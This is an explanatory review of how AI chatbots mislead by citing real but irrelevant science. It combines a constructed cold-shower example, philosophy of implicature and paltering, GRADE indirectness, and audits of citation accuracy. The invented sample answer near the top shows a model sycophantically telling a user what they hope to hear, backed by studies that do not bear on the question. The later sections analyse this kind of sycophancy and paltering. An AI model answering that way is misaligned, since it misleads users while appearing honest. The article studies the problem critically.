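# Real but irrelevant science as a persuasion tactic in AI model outputs

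## How a true finding can fail to support a claim

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often cite scientific findings to support what they write. In some answers, the finding is real and accurately described but has little or nothing to do with the claim it is meant to support. We can call this *tangential citation*. People usually check a citation by opening the source to see whether it contains the finding, and a tangential citation passes that check.

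The following answer is constructed for illustration. A user writes that they have taken a cold shower every morning for two months, and asks whether the habit is making them more creative. The model replies:

> It probably is. Immersion in cold water raises noradrenaline, a chemical messenger the brain uses in arousal and attention. A drug that acts on noradrenaline receptors made rats better at shifting attention from one kind of cue to another, a form of mental flexibility. People who sat in cold water also reported a better mood afterwards. What you are noticing fits the science.

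All three findings are accurate. Physiologists have repeatedly measured a rise in noradrenaline in people sitting in cold water. The rat experiment, in which the drug was atipamezole, appears in the review article *The role of noradrenaline in cognition and cognitive disorders*. The mood result comes from a 2023 brain-imaging study, *Short-Term Head-Out Whole-Body Cold-Water Immersion Facilitates Positive Affect*. But none of the three is about creativity, and there is no other evidence in the answer for the "probably" at its start.

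### Where such answers come from

A *language model* is a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. This process does not require a source, so a model working from its training alone can produce an author, a journal and a year that look like a reference even if the paper does not exist. Many products therefore add *web search with citations*, in which the software runs a search and feeds the pages it finds into the model, which then writes an answer with links. The link shows that a page exists, but auditors of these products have often found that the page does not support the sentence next to the link.

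*Preference training* happens after the model has learned to predict text. Developers collect competing answers to the same question, have raters pick the better one, and adjust the model so that it writes more answers like the ones they chose. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the raters are people. An *AI judge*, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers, can do the same work far more cheaply. A rater with a minute will see that the cold-shower answer is friendly and cites research, but will need longer to see that a drug experiment on rats has no bearing on the user's mornings.

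*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "insincere flattery and agreement to please". Someone who asks whether their cold showers are making them more creative is probably hoping for a yes. A sycophantic model can just say yes, which the user may discount, or it can say yes and cite three studies.

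### Fabricated, misreported, tangential, indirect

A source *supports* a claim when its content gives good reason to believe the claim. A cited source can fail to do this in several ways, and each requires a different check.

A *fabricated citation* refers to a work that does not exist. If the model had credited the creativity effect to a 2021 trial that nobody ran, a reader could quickly discover this by searching for the title.

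A *misreported source* is a real work that an answer credits with a finding it does not contain. Sam Illingworth (2026) gives a clear example in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a 2018 paper co-written with Kirsten Jack, and the summary said the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of workshops in Manchester and Bristol where community groups wrote poems about environmental change. It did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. Illingworth points out that a precise figure makes a sentence feel checked, and reports spotting the error only from having written the paper.

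Illingworth has since more or less stopped seeing invented references, but now sees overclaiming, where a correlation becomes a cause or a limitation becomes a key finding. This is one person's experience. Illingworth recommends demanding the original source for every factual statement, along with the exact sentence that supports it, and then opening the source, which takes about two minutes. The 27% would fail this check. The cold-shower answer would mostly pass, since a model could produce an exact and honest quotation for each of the three findings. The error is in concluding "it probably is" from those quotations, and readers have to judge that inference themselves because they can't look it up.

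*Indirect evidence* is evidence about a different population, treatment, comparison or outcome from the one in the claim. It can still be useful. For example, a good trial of whether cold showers make students more creative would be indirect evidence about a retired plumber, but it would still be worth considering. Tangential citations are the extreme case, in which the study differs so much from the claim that it gives almost no support. There is no sharp boundary, so it helps to have a way to measure how indirect a study is.

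### How readers fill the gap

The cold-shower answer doesn't include the claim that a better mood after cold water makes a person more creative. Readers infer it, and *Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher H. P. Grice, explains how. Grice argued that people in conversation presume that the other party is cooperating, which includes following the maxim of relation, "Be relevant". In his example, a driver standing by a stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver assumes that the garage is, or may be, open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant. Grice called what the passer-by conveys without saying it an *implicature*.

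The same reasoning applies to the cold-shower answer. The user asked about creativity, and the answer mentions mood. That would be strange to mention unless mood after cold water were relevant to creativity, so the user presumes that it is.

Grice distinguished between breaking a conversational maxim openly and breaking it quietly, which he wrote is liable to mislead. A teacher who recommends a pupil for a philosophy job by praising his English and regular attendance breaks a maxim openly, and the reader infers that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Citing an irrelevant rat study breaks a maxim quietly when the user doesn't know the field, because noticing the irrelevance takes the knowledge the user came to the chatbot for. Extra detail can make this worse because, as Grice remarked, hearers may be misled by assuming there is some point in providing it.

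His paper also helps explain why nobody can call such an answer false. A speaker can say something true while implicating something false. Grice applied this even to the sentence "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave." The speaker has indicated that bravery follows from being English, but on Grice's view the sentence would not be strictly false if it did not follow. Badly supported answers rely heavily on words like "therefore", "so" and "fits the science" to imply a connection. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause. Here, "None of these studies measured creativity" would have cancelled it without changing any of the findings.

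In a talk to statisticians, Jennifer Saul roughly defined a liar as someone who knowingly says something false in order to deceive, and a deliberately misleading speaker as someone who uses a truth to lead the audience into a false belief. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, uses herself as an example. "I'm an expert on statistics" would be a lie, while "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel" would be true but could leave much the same impression. Many people feel that misleading is less wrong than lying. Philosophers on both sides of the long-running debate about this accept that true statements can produce false beliefs. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* sets out Saul's argument that the distinction has no moral weight of its own, and Seana Shiffrin's argument that lying is distinctively wrong.

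Saul's main example is close to a tangential citation, but made by people instead of an AI model. Benford's law describes how often each digit tends to appear in certain sets of numbers, and analysts sometimes use it to look for election fraud. After the 2020 US presidential election, people correctly pointed out that Joe Biden's precinct-level vote totals in key states did not follow the first-digit version of the law. Walter Mebane, an expert on the method, had written in 2006 that the test was worth taking seriously, which was also fair. But the law does not apply to the first digits of precinct totals, because precincts are small and their partisan make-up influences which digits come first. Within days, Mebane wrote a new paper saying that the results were no evidence of fraud, but people were already using the two true statements to support a conspiracy theory.

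*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tests how well a true statement can deceive. *Paltering* is misleading someone with true statements, and the paper opens with Bill Clinton's 1998 assurance that "there is not a sexual relationship", which was accurate in the present tense. In one study, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was working for the experimenters. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer secretly planned to develop it commercially. When the seller asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered with a line such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

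Afterwards, 92% of the sellers who heard the truth believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The difference between the palter and the lie was not statistically significant. The sellers' minimum prices followed their beliefs, at about $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. When the experimenters revealed the buyer's plans, sellers rated the palterer's honesty at about 3 on a seven-point scale and the truth-teller's at 6.

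One of the paper's five authors is Francesca Gino, whose other work has drawn allegations of data manipulation, so it matters who collected the data. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where the paper's authors report who collected which data, three co-authors state that Gino helped collect data only for a pilot survey of executives, and the fourth did not know. There is therefore less reason to doubt the land negotiation data than the survey data.

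The experiment still differs from the cold-shower case in two ways. First, the buyer meant to deceive. Second, a record of building only houses is decent evidence that a developer will build houses again, so the sellers reasoned well from a misleading sample of the facts. A reader who takes the rat study as evidence about cold showers and creativity is reasoning from something that was hardly evidence at all. The experiment shows that a true statement can mislead almost as well as a lie, but it doesn't show whether an irrelevant true statement can.

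A palterer keeps track of the truth in order to steer people away from it. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) described a speaker who ignores it. For Frankfurt, the essence of bullshit is indifference to how things really are. The bullshitter's statements may be true, but he "picks them out, or makes them up, to suit his purpose". This describes well how someone might assemble three encouraging studies about cold water. The fit is imperfect because a speaker can take great care that every sentence is true and still not care whether the sentences answer the question. A test that looks only at concern for the truth of each sentence would miss such a speaker. In a tangential citation, the speaker is indifferent to whether the finding bears on the claim. Frankfurt also allowed that digressions and innocent irrelevancies are not always bull, and a stray fact about rats does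 no harm until someone offers it as a reason to believe a claim.

### How much a finding is worth

Grice confessed that he found questions about the kinds of relevance "exceedingly difficult" and left them for later. For evidence, at least, probability theory supplies a workable measure. A finding supports a claim to the degree that it is likelier if the claim is true than if the claim is false. With H for the claim and E for the finding, the measure is the *likelihood ratio*:

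$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

A ratio of 3 means that the finding is three times as likely in a world where the claim holds. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is worthless as evidence for this particular claim, however good the study behind it. Below 1, it counts against the claim. To update a belief, a reader converts the starting probability (the *prior*) into odds and multiplies:

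$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times LR_3$$

Suppose a reader starts out giving a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the idea that cold showers raise creativity. The reader treats each of the three studies as respectable evidence that multiplies the odds by 3. Together they multiply the odds by 27, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. If each study should multiply the odds by only 1.1, the three together multiply them by about 1.33, and the right answer is roughly 13%. The reader's estimate is more than 60 percentage points too high, even though every statement they read was true.

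Nobody has measured these factors, and the 3 and the 1.1 only illustrate the mechanism. The gap does not depend much on the exact choice, because a more cautious reader who counts each study as a factor of 2 still arrives at 47%. Weak findings also add up slowly. It would take about 35 separate findings worth 1.1 each to justify the 75% that the first reader reached with three.

Even 1.1 may be too high. People might feel better after a cold shower even if it did nothing for their creativity, so the mood study's result is nearly as likely whether or not the claim is true. The figure is above 1 only because a good mood might help people have ideas. The multiplication also assumes that the findings are independent of one another, given whether the claim is true. The noradrenaline rise and the rat experiment are parts of the same argument about one brain chemical, so a careful reader would not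 count both in full.

Selection is another problem. A model that can draw on the whole scientific literature could find three encouraging studies for almost any pleasant habit, helpful or not. If such studies are about as easy to find for false claims as for true ones, their presence in an answer is almost no evidence that the claim is true. Similarly, in the Benford example, the first digits of precinct totals can be expected to deviate from Benford's law even in an honest count, so finding a deviation would do little to distinguish an honest count from a stolen one.

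### Medicine's test for indirect evidence

Guideline panels in medicine face this problem because the patients they advise are often unlike the patients in the trials. Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. One reason for lowering a rating is *indirectness*, which *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines as a mismatch between the question and the best available evidence in the population, intervention, comparison or outcome. The panel writes down its question in those terms and compares the studies with it. If the panel judges that a substantial mismatch is likely to change the size of the effect substantially, it lowers the rating by one level, or occasionally by two.

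The cold-shower answer can go through the same exercise.

| | The user's question | Noradrenaline rise | Rat experiment | Mood study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | An adult two months into the habit | Human volunteers | Rats | 33 healthy adults not used to cold water |
| Intervention | A cold shower every morning | Immersion in cold water | The drug atipamezole | One five-minute immersion at about 20 °C |
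| Comparison | The same life without cold showers | The same people before immersion | Rats without the drug | The same people beforehand, with no control group |
| Outcome | Creativity | Level of a chemical messenger | Shifting attention between cues | Self-reported mood |

Some kinds of mismatch matter more than others. Guyatt and colleagues see little need, as a rule, to mark evidence down for differences in population, because relative effects tend to be similar across groups of patients, such as children and adults or people with and without diabetes. This reasoning does not extend to rats. Differences in the intervention warrant marking down more often, as do differences in the comparison, especially when a trial tests a new drug against a placebo although an effective treatment already exists. They expect the most trouble with outcomes. Trials often measure a *surrogate*, a stand-in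 for what patients care about, such as bone density in place of fractures, and improvement in the surrogate frequently fails to bring improvement in the outcome itself. How far to mark down depends on how closely the surrogate tracks that outcome. In kidney patients, measures of calcium and phosphate metabolism are so remote from fractures that Guyatt and colleagues would mark the evidence down two levels, whereas they might mark it down only one for bone density.

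All three findings in the cold-shower answer concern a different outcome from the one claimed, and the noradrenaline finding may even point the wrong way. *Dopaminergic and Noradrenergic Contributions to Divergent and Convergent Creativity Task Performance* (Beversdorf, 2025) reviews 21 studies of noradrenaline and creative tasks. All 21 used convergent tasks, which have one right answer, such as finding the word that goes with "apple", "cone" and "tree" (it is "pine"). People did better with less noradrenaline activity in 17 of the studies, and three showed no effect. Only two of the studies also looked at divergent tasks, such as thinking of many uses for a brick, which are probably closer to what the user has in mind. The review is weakened because Beversdorf added 12 papers from personal knowledge that the systematic search had missed, and because many of the experiments found an effect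 only after putting people under stress. But if the noradrenaline finding should have a ratio of 0.8 instead of 1.1, a reader who started at 10% should end slightly below 10%, even though all three findings are accurate and were presented as support.

The rat experiment doesn't match the claim in any row of the table, and related findings are more mixed than the answer suggests. According to the same review article that describes the atipamezole result, idazoxan, another drug that blocks the same type of receptor, impaired this kind of attention shifting in rats.

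The mood finding, which looks like the safest of the three, came from a study with no control group, in which people new to cold water had one short immersion. Schepanski, Batta and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-water exposure and psychological outcomes in adults*, pooled 13 studies with 4,105 participants and concluded that the evidence does not establish that cold water improves mood. Several estimates shrank when they left out the studies that had no control group. Their largest study, a Dutch trial, is much closer to the user's situation. In it, 3,018 healthy adults either took cold showers of 30 to 90 seconds at home for a month or kept to their usual routine. An answer that cited this trial would match the question well on population, intervention and comparison, but not on outcome, because the trial measured wellbeing and sickness absence rather than creativity. Creativity is not among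 the outcomes that Schepanski and colleagues set out to review, or among those listed in *Effects of cold-water immersion on health and wellbeing*, a review of 11 randomised trials by Cain, Brinsley and colleagues (2025), although that list includes concentration and alertness. A study outside the scope of both reviews may have tested creativity, but on this evidence an honest answer would tell the user that nobody seems to know whether cold water affects it.

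Under GRADE, evidence that doesn't match the question exactly can still support a claim. Guyatt and colleagues complain that guideline panels sometimes declare that there is no evidence when they mean no direct evidence. They describe a team advising on heart valves for dialysis patients. Mechanical valves require long-term blood thinners, and the direct studies of bleeding in these patients were very weak. The team turned to five randomised trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients, which found about three times as much bleeding with warfarin as with placebo. The team marked this evidence down one step for indirectness and still rated it as moderate. The drug and the harm were the same, and there was little reason to expect warfarin to act differently in people on dialysis.

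Excellent evidence can stop supporting a claim when circumstances change. Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. The omicron variants that followed had a changed spike protein, which the antibodies barely neutralised in the laboratory. The trials were still sound, and an accurate summary of them would have read the same, but the WHO's panel now judged them very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs.

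Indirect evidence does not mislead when the writer labels it as indirect. For example, it is honest to write, "There are no trials on creativity; one small study found a better mood after a single cold bath." But even experts neglect the label. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of guideline recommendations that panels had marked as "expert opinion". Most of these recommendations rested on indirect evidence that nobody had labeled as such.

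### Whether a model means it

The word "tactic" normally implies a plan, but for AI answers it is safer to let it describe an effect on readers: irrelevant science can make a claim look better supported than it is. Whether anything in the model aims at that effect is a separate question, and not all the concepts above require an answer to it. Paltering, as Rogers and colleagues defined it for their participants, requires a speaker who knows that the truth will mislead. Saul's further category of *negligent misleading* covers someone who says something true without taking enough care over whether it is likely to mislead. In her example, a public health official truthfully announces that confirmed covid-19 cases are falling, without considering that a shortage of tests will lead people to misread the figure. Saul's standard of care depends on the speaker's role. A bartender chatting with a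 friend is held to a lower standard than an official at a press conference, and a company that sells answers to health questions looks more like the official.

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can be said to have intent. Liang and colleagues report the view of Carl Bergstrom and a co-author that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, so any intent belongs to its designers. Liang and colleagues prefer the term "effective intent", meaning the outcomes a system prioritizes in practice. They have measured how preference training changes the amount of paltering in models' answers. They also borrow a distinction between "hard" bullshit, which aims to mislead the audience about the speaker's purpose, and "soft" bullshit, which is mere indifference to truth.

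The cold-shower answer fits either description. Preference training may have rewarded the model for saying yes and citing studies because people like such answers. Or the model may simply be reproducing the style of wellness articles, which often mention noradrenaline and cold water together. The text of one answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers would need to run an experiment that controls what information the model has and what its training rewards.

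## Audits of the sources that AI answers cite

Researchers can measure how often citations fail without knowing a model's intent. They collect many AI answers, open the cited sources and compare them with the text. The field is young, and researchers have not settled on a method. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on AI-written text that comes with evidence, 96 of them from 2024, and counted 300 different metrics. None of the audits described here focuses mainly on tangential citations, but several have a category that would include some of them.

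### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most audits follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims, often one per sentence.
2. Pair each claim with the source cited for it.
3. Open the source and extract its text.
4. Compare the text with the claim, and label the source as supporting the claim, partly supporting it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) includes a review of 234 answers from Vicuna-13B, an early open model that was given three retrieved passages for each question. The cited evidence supported the answer in 44.4% of cases, partly supported it in 24.8%, contradicted it in 10.7% and was irrelevant in 12.0%. The remaining answers had other problems, such as being unclear.

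The first two steps determine what an audit can catch. If the cold-shower answer had a link after each of its three findings, all three would pass, but the conclusion they are meant to support, "It probably is", would have no link of its own. Audits differ in how they treat such sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Its software would pair "It probably is" with the noradrenaline study, and an AI judge might fail the sentence if it could work out what "it" meant. But the software would not check the last sentence, "What you are noticing fits the science", because it comes after the final link. If the model had written "Cold showers make people more creative" and linked that sentence to the mood study, any of these audits should have caught the problem, although the argument would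 have been equally weak.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and what they intend to do. Audits have mostly checked existence and support. Adequacy is closest to what GRADE calls indirectness, and it is harder to automate because the judge must know something about the user.

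People also make citation errors, so AI error rates need a human baseline. According to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a 2017 review of 15 studies found a quotation error rate of 14.5% in published papers. In most of these errors, the source failed to substantiate the statement, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of the medical literature that found a rate of 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%. Rates in individual studies range from 6.7% to more than 80%, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how strict the checkers are.

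### SourceCheckup and larger audits

The best-known early audit of medical answers is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. The system generates medical questions like those people post on forums, collects a model's answers, breaks them into statements and uses GPT-4 to compare each statement with its source. Across seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one. The unsupported statements were probably concentrated in certain answers, because if they had been spread evenly over answers of several statements each, well over half of the answers would have contained one.

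In *Verified Misguidance*, a much larger audit, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models with web search and obtained 761,495 citations they could check. An AI judge scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully each sentence reflected the page it cited, and 30.6% of the citations scored 1 or 2. A separate score measured whether the type of source suited the subject (a personal blog may be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one), and 27.1% failed.

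Models that cited few unsuitable sources tended to misrepresent their sources more often, and vice versa. Only 8.0% of the sources cited by OpenAI's gpt-5 were of unsuitable types, but it misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were of unsuitable types. When a user asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so readers could not tell from the answers alone how well they were sourced. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs that mostly did not contain what the models attributed to them.

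Onweller and colleagues come closer to measuring tangential citation because they score topic and support separately. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the claim's facts. The proprietary models scored between 81% and 96% on topic, but only between 39% and 77% on support. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its citations were on topic, but only 47.7% passed the support test, so at least 46% were on topic without supporting the claim.

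That 46% is not a rate of tangential citation, because a page also failed the support test if it gave a different date or figure. The topic test was also rough, since the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page. Still, these models evidently find a page on the right topic much more easily than one that supports the sentence. Letting them search longer widened the gap. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, while both stayed above 92% on topic.

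In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an audit of commercial AI tools for legal research, Magesh, Surani and colleagues describe the equivalent failure with court cases. They call an answer "misgrounded" if it cites a real authority that does not support the proposition, and they count it as a hallucination even when it states the law correctly. A lawyer who relied on such an answer would still have no case to cite for the rule in court.

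### OpenBioRQ: existence and support

When a benchmark question has a known answer, a model may reproduce the source usually cited for it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) avoids this by using 12,553 biomedical questions that researchers have not yet settled, many of them from official lists of research priorities. The models can search ten biomedical databases in up to ten rounds before answering. Jeong audited 4,863 citations from GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which are open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

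The audit first checks whether each citation's identifier leads to a real record. About 35 of the 4,863 (0.7%) did not. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the software had recorded temporary database failures as missing papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a 2023 study which found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%.

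For each real record, an AI judge then reads the title and abstract and decides whether the paper supports the claim, partly supports it or does not support it. Jeong calls a real record that does not support its claim a *wrong-paper* citation. GLM-5.1 is the main judge, and Anthropic's Opus-4.7 judges the citations again as a check.

| Model | Citations that exist | Real citations judged by GLM-5.1 | Supporting (GLM-5.1) | Partly supporting (GLM-5.1) | Wrong paper (GLM-5.1) | Wrong paper (Opus-4.7) |
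|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| All three | 99.3% | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

GLM-5.1 stands out because both judges found that most of its real citations pointed to the wrong paper, but this result rests on only 97 citations. A caption in the paper also describes the model as having "near-perfect existence", which conflicts with the audit's own figure of 84.7%. Qwen3.6 is a better example of a model that looks reliable if one checks only whether its citations exist. Of its citations, 99.6% led to a real record, but between about one in eight and one in five of those pointed to the wrong paper.

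The overall rate mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the citations. The unweighted average of the three models' rates is about 30%. Jeong did not audit the citations of the proprietary models tested on the same benchmark, including GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7.

Some wrong-paper citations are very different from tangential ones. In Jeong's opening example, a model reports, roughly correctly, that an mRNA vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic covid-19. It names the right trial, but the identifier it gives belongs to a study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine. The model seems to have attached the wrong identifier to a sound claim. Anyone who opened the link would notice this error at once, but they might not notice a tangential citation as quickly.

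In 879 answers, Jeong found no clear association between having a wrong-paper citation and failing a separate check that the answer rested on real evidence. The problem also occurs in AI-written reference answers, which some developers use to grade other models. Nearly all the papers cited in Jeong's own set of reference answers existed, but about 74% did not support the claim they were cited for.

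### Why "partial" may matter most

The GLM-5.1 judge labelled 46.7% of citations as partly supporting the claim, the largest class in the table under that judge, and 37.4% as fully supporting it. The two judges' labels differ much more on partial support than on wrong papers. Opus-4.7 labelled 28.1% of citations as partial, which leaves roughly 60% as fully supporting.

The label "partial" covers different situations. One paper may establish half of a two-part claim, which is a minor fault if another source covers the rest. Another may have studied the right treatment in the wrong population, or be only loosely connected to the claim. In the earlier odds calculation, one paper labelled "partial" might deserve a factor of 3 and another a factor of 1.1. An eye study cited for a vaccine claim is unlikely to fool anyone who opens it, but a reader who only skims a paper on the right subject, with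 some of the right content, could miss the problem. The audits did not measure what readers believed, so they do not show whether such papers persuade anyone.

Jeong had a judge re-examine 25 of the more substantive partial citations under a stricter rule that counted tangential evidence, evidence from the wrong population and evidence pointing the wrong way as no support. Ten of the 25 failed. Jeong estimates that counting such cases as failures would raise the overall failure rate to about 25%. If 40% of all partial citations failed, the rate would be about 22% using Opus-4.7's labels and 35% using GLM-5.1's. The sample is too small to choose between these figures, since it is compatible with a true share of failures anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

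Seo and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. Their five-point scale was designed to catch intermediate distortions, such as a dropped qualifier or a claim attached to tangential context, but most of the citations they checked were either fully supported or not supported at all. The difference may come from the questions. Jeong chose questions that no study has settled, so even a careful model has to cite indirect evidence and would be expected to get many partial labels. Many of the Stack Exchange questions probably have direct answers online. If this is right, partial support should be most common where research is thin, as it is for cold showers and creativity. But this explanation is a guess, because the two audits also used different judges and rubrics, and Jeong's judge read only abstracts.

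### How far to trust an AI judge

All of the large audits above depend on AI judges, and the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus on SourceCheckup statements more often than the physicians agreed with one another. Seo and colleagues compared their judge with the majority view of three people on 200 examples for each type of label. The judge's Cohen's kappa was between 0.79 and 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

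Jeong's results are less reassuring. The two AI judges, Opus-4.7 and GLM-5.1, agreed well with each other on which citations pointed to the wrong paper, with a kappa of 0.755. A person without medical training then labelled 50 citations, deliberately chosen to include many that the judges had flagged as pointing to the wrong paper or had disagreed on. The person flagged 6 of the 50, Opus-4.7 flagged 11 and GLM-5.1 flagged 18. Both judges caught five of the person's six, but kappa with the person's labels was only 0.51 for Opus-4.7 and 0.29 for GLM-5.1.

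Jeong gives two possible explanations. The AI judges may be too strict, in which case the true rate is below 15.9%. Or the human reader may have accepted papers because they were on the right topic, without noticing that they did not establish the claim. Tangential citations can lead readers to make this mistake, and if this reader made it, experts would find more failures. Jeong has not yet had experts label the citations, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

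Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested how well eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, check citations. They assembled 1,453 citations, many of which researchers had deliberately distorted, and sorted the errors into nine types. The models had the most trouble with errors that require understanding the source, such as overgeneralising a finding or citing a paper that contains no evidence for the claim. Letting the models reason at length before answering raised their average score by 13 points when they had to name the type of error, but by only 1.4 points when they just had to say whether the citation was correct. Only 25 of the citations were of the "partial evidence" type, so the test gives little indication of how well AI judges handle this type, which Jeong found to be a large class.

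### Where the citation comes from

Audits compare an answer with its sources, so they can't show whether the model got a statement from the source it cites. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, distinguish a *correct* citation, whose source supports the statement, from a *faithful* one, whose source the model used to produce the statement. A citation would be correct but unfaithful if, for example, the model used only its training to state that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and then cited a document that happened to support this.

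They studied this inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated fact in the same form. Its instructions were to cite the document only if it had used it. After the answer word, the model could either open a bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured its preference for the bracket, *d*, as the difference between the model's internal scores for the two symbols. They then copied the values from one part of the network in one run into the same part in the other run, a technique called *activation patching*, and calculated how much of the difference in citing this restored:

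$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that they had no effect.

Many parts of the network affected whether the model cited the document. In one of the earliest steps, which matched names, the network marked "Uganda" in the document and carried the mark over to "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, yet copying only the values at that word was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences, although one would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the relevant parts by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had been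 missing, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers.

If larger models also rely on matching names, they could cite a paper on noradrenaline in any answer that mentions noradrenaline, whether or not the paper bears on the user's question. This goes beyond the evidence. Van Dort and Heuss studied one small model on simple facts and did not trace how it produced its answers, so they inferred the separation between answering and citing rather than observing it. Their unrelated documents were randomly chosen facts. A document giving Uganda's population would have been a better test for tangential citation, since it shares the name but does not answer the question.

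Larger models sometimes answer correctly but point to the wrong evidence. *CiteVQA* (2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about long PDF documents and required them to mark the exact passage, table or figure that supported each answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone but 59 when the evidence also had to be right, according to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*.

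### Which papers models treat as support

A model may also overestimate how relevant a paper is to a subject. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested this with a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The review covered 102 articles, of which 18 discussed the pattern in substance and 84 only mentioned it in passing. Three AI tools given all 102 articles correctly identified the 18, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions (about 34 to 66 articles) as substantial.

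Two experts then read literature summaries by the same tools, without knowing which tool had written each one, and found them largely accurate but short on insight. One of the experts was the lead author of the original review, and the test covered a single narrow topic. Even so, these tools could describe papers fairly well while misjudging their relevance, and a model has to do both to produce a tangential citation.

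When the tools had to search for the papers themselves, the best of the five found 42 of the 102. After one of the researchers logged in to a university library, that tool found 82 and another found 79, up from 15. A model that can't open the most relevant study might cite a less relevant one that it can open, although Al Kalbani and colleagues did not test this.

Models also seem unlikely to cite work in order to disagree with it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the roughly 64,000 sentences that contained citations from 1,746 language-technology conference papers. Six models filled each gap with a new sentence citing real papers, using the sentences on either side and some details about the paper. An AI judge then labelled each original and each replacement as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

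Of the human authors' citations, 19% were contrasting and 21% were supporting. All six models produced fewer contrasting citations, between 10.7% and 17.2%, and five of them produced more supporting ones, up to 41%. The models replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of contrasting sentences with supporting ones, but only 3.6% to 7.6% of supporting sentences with contrasting ones. A second AI judge found even fewer contrasting citations in the models' sentences, and human annotators saw the same trend. The models were given only two neighbouring sentences, which may explain some of the lost criticism but doesn't easily explain why most of them added support.

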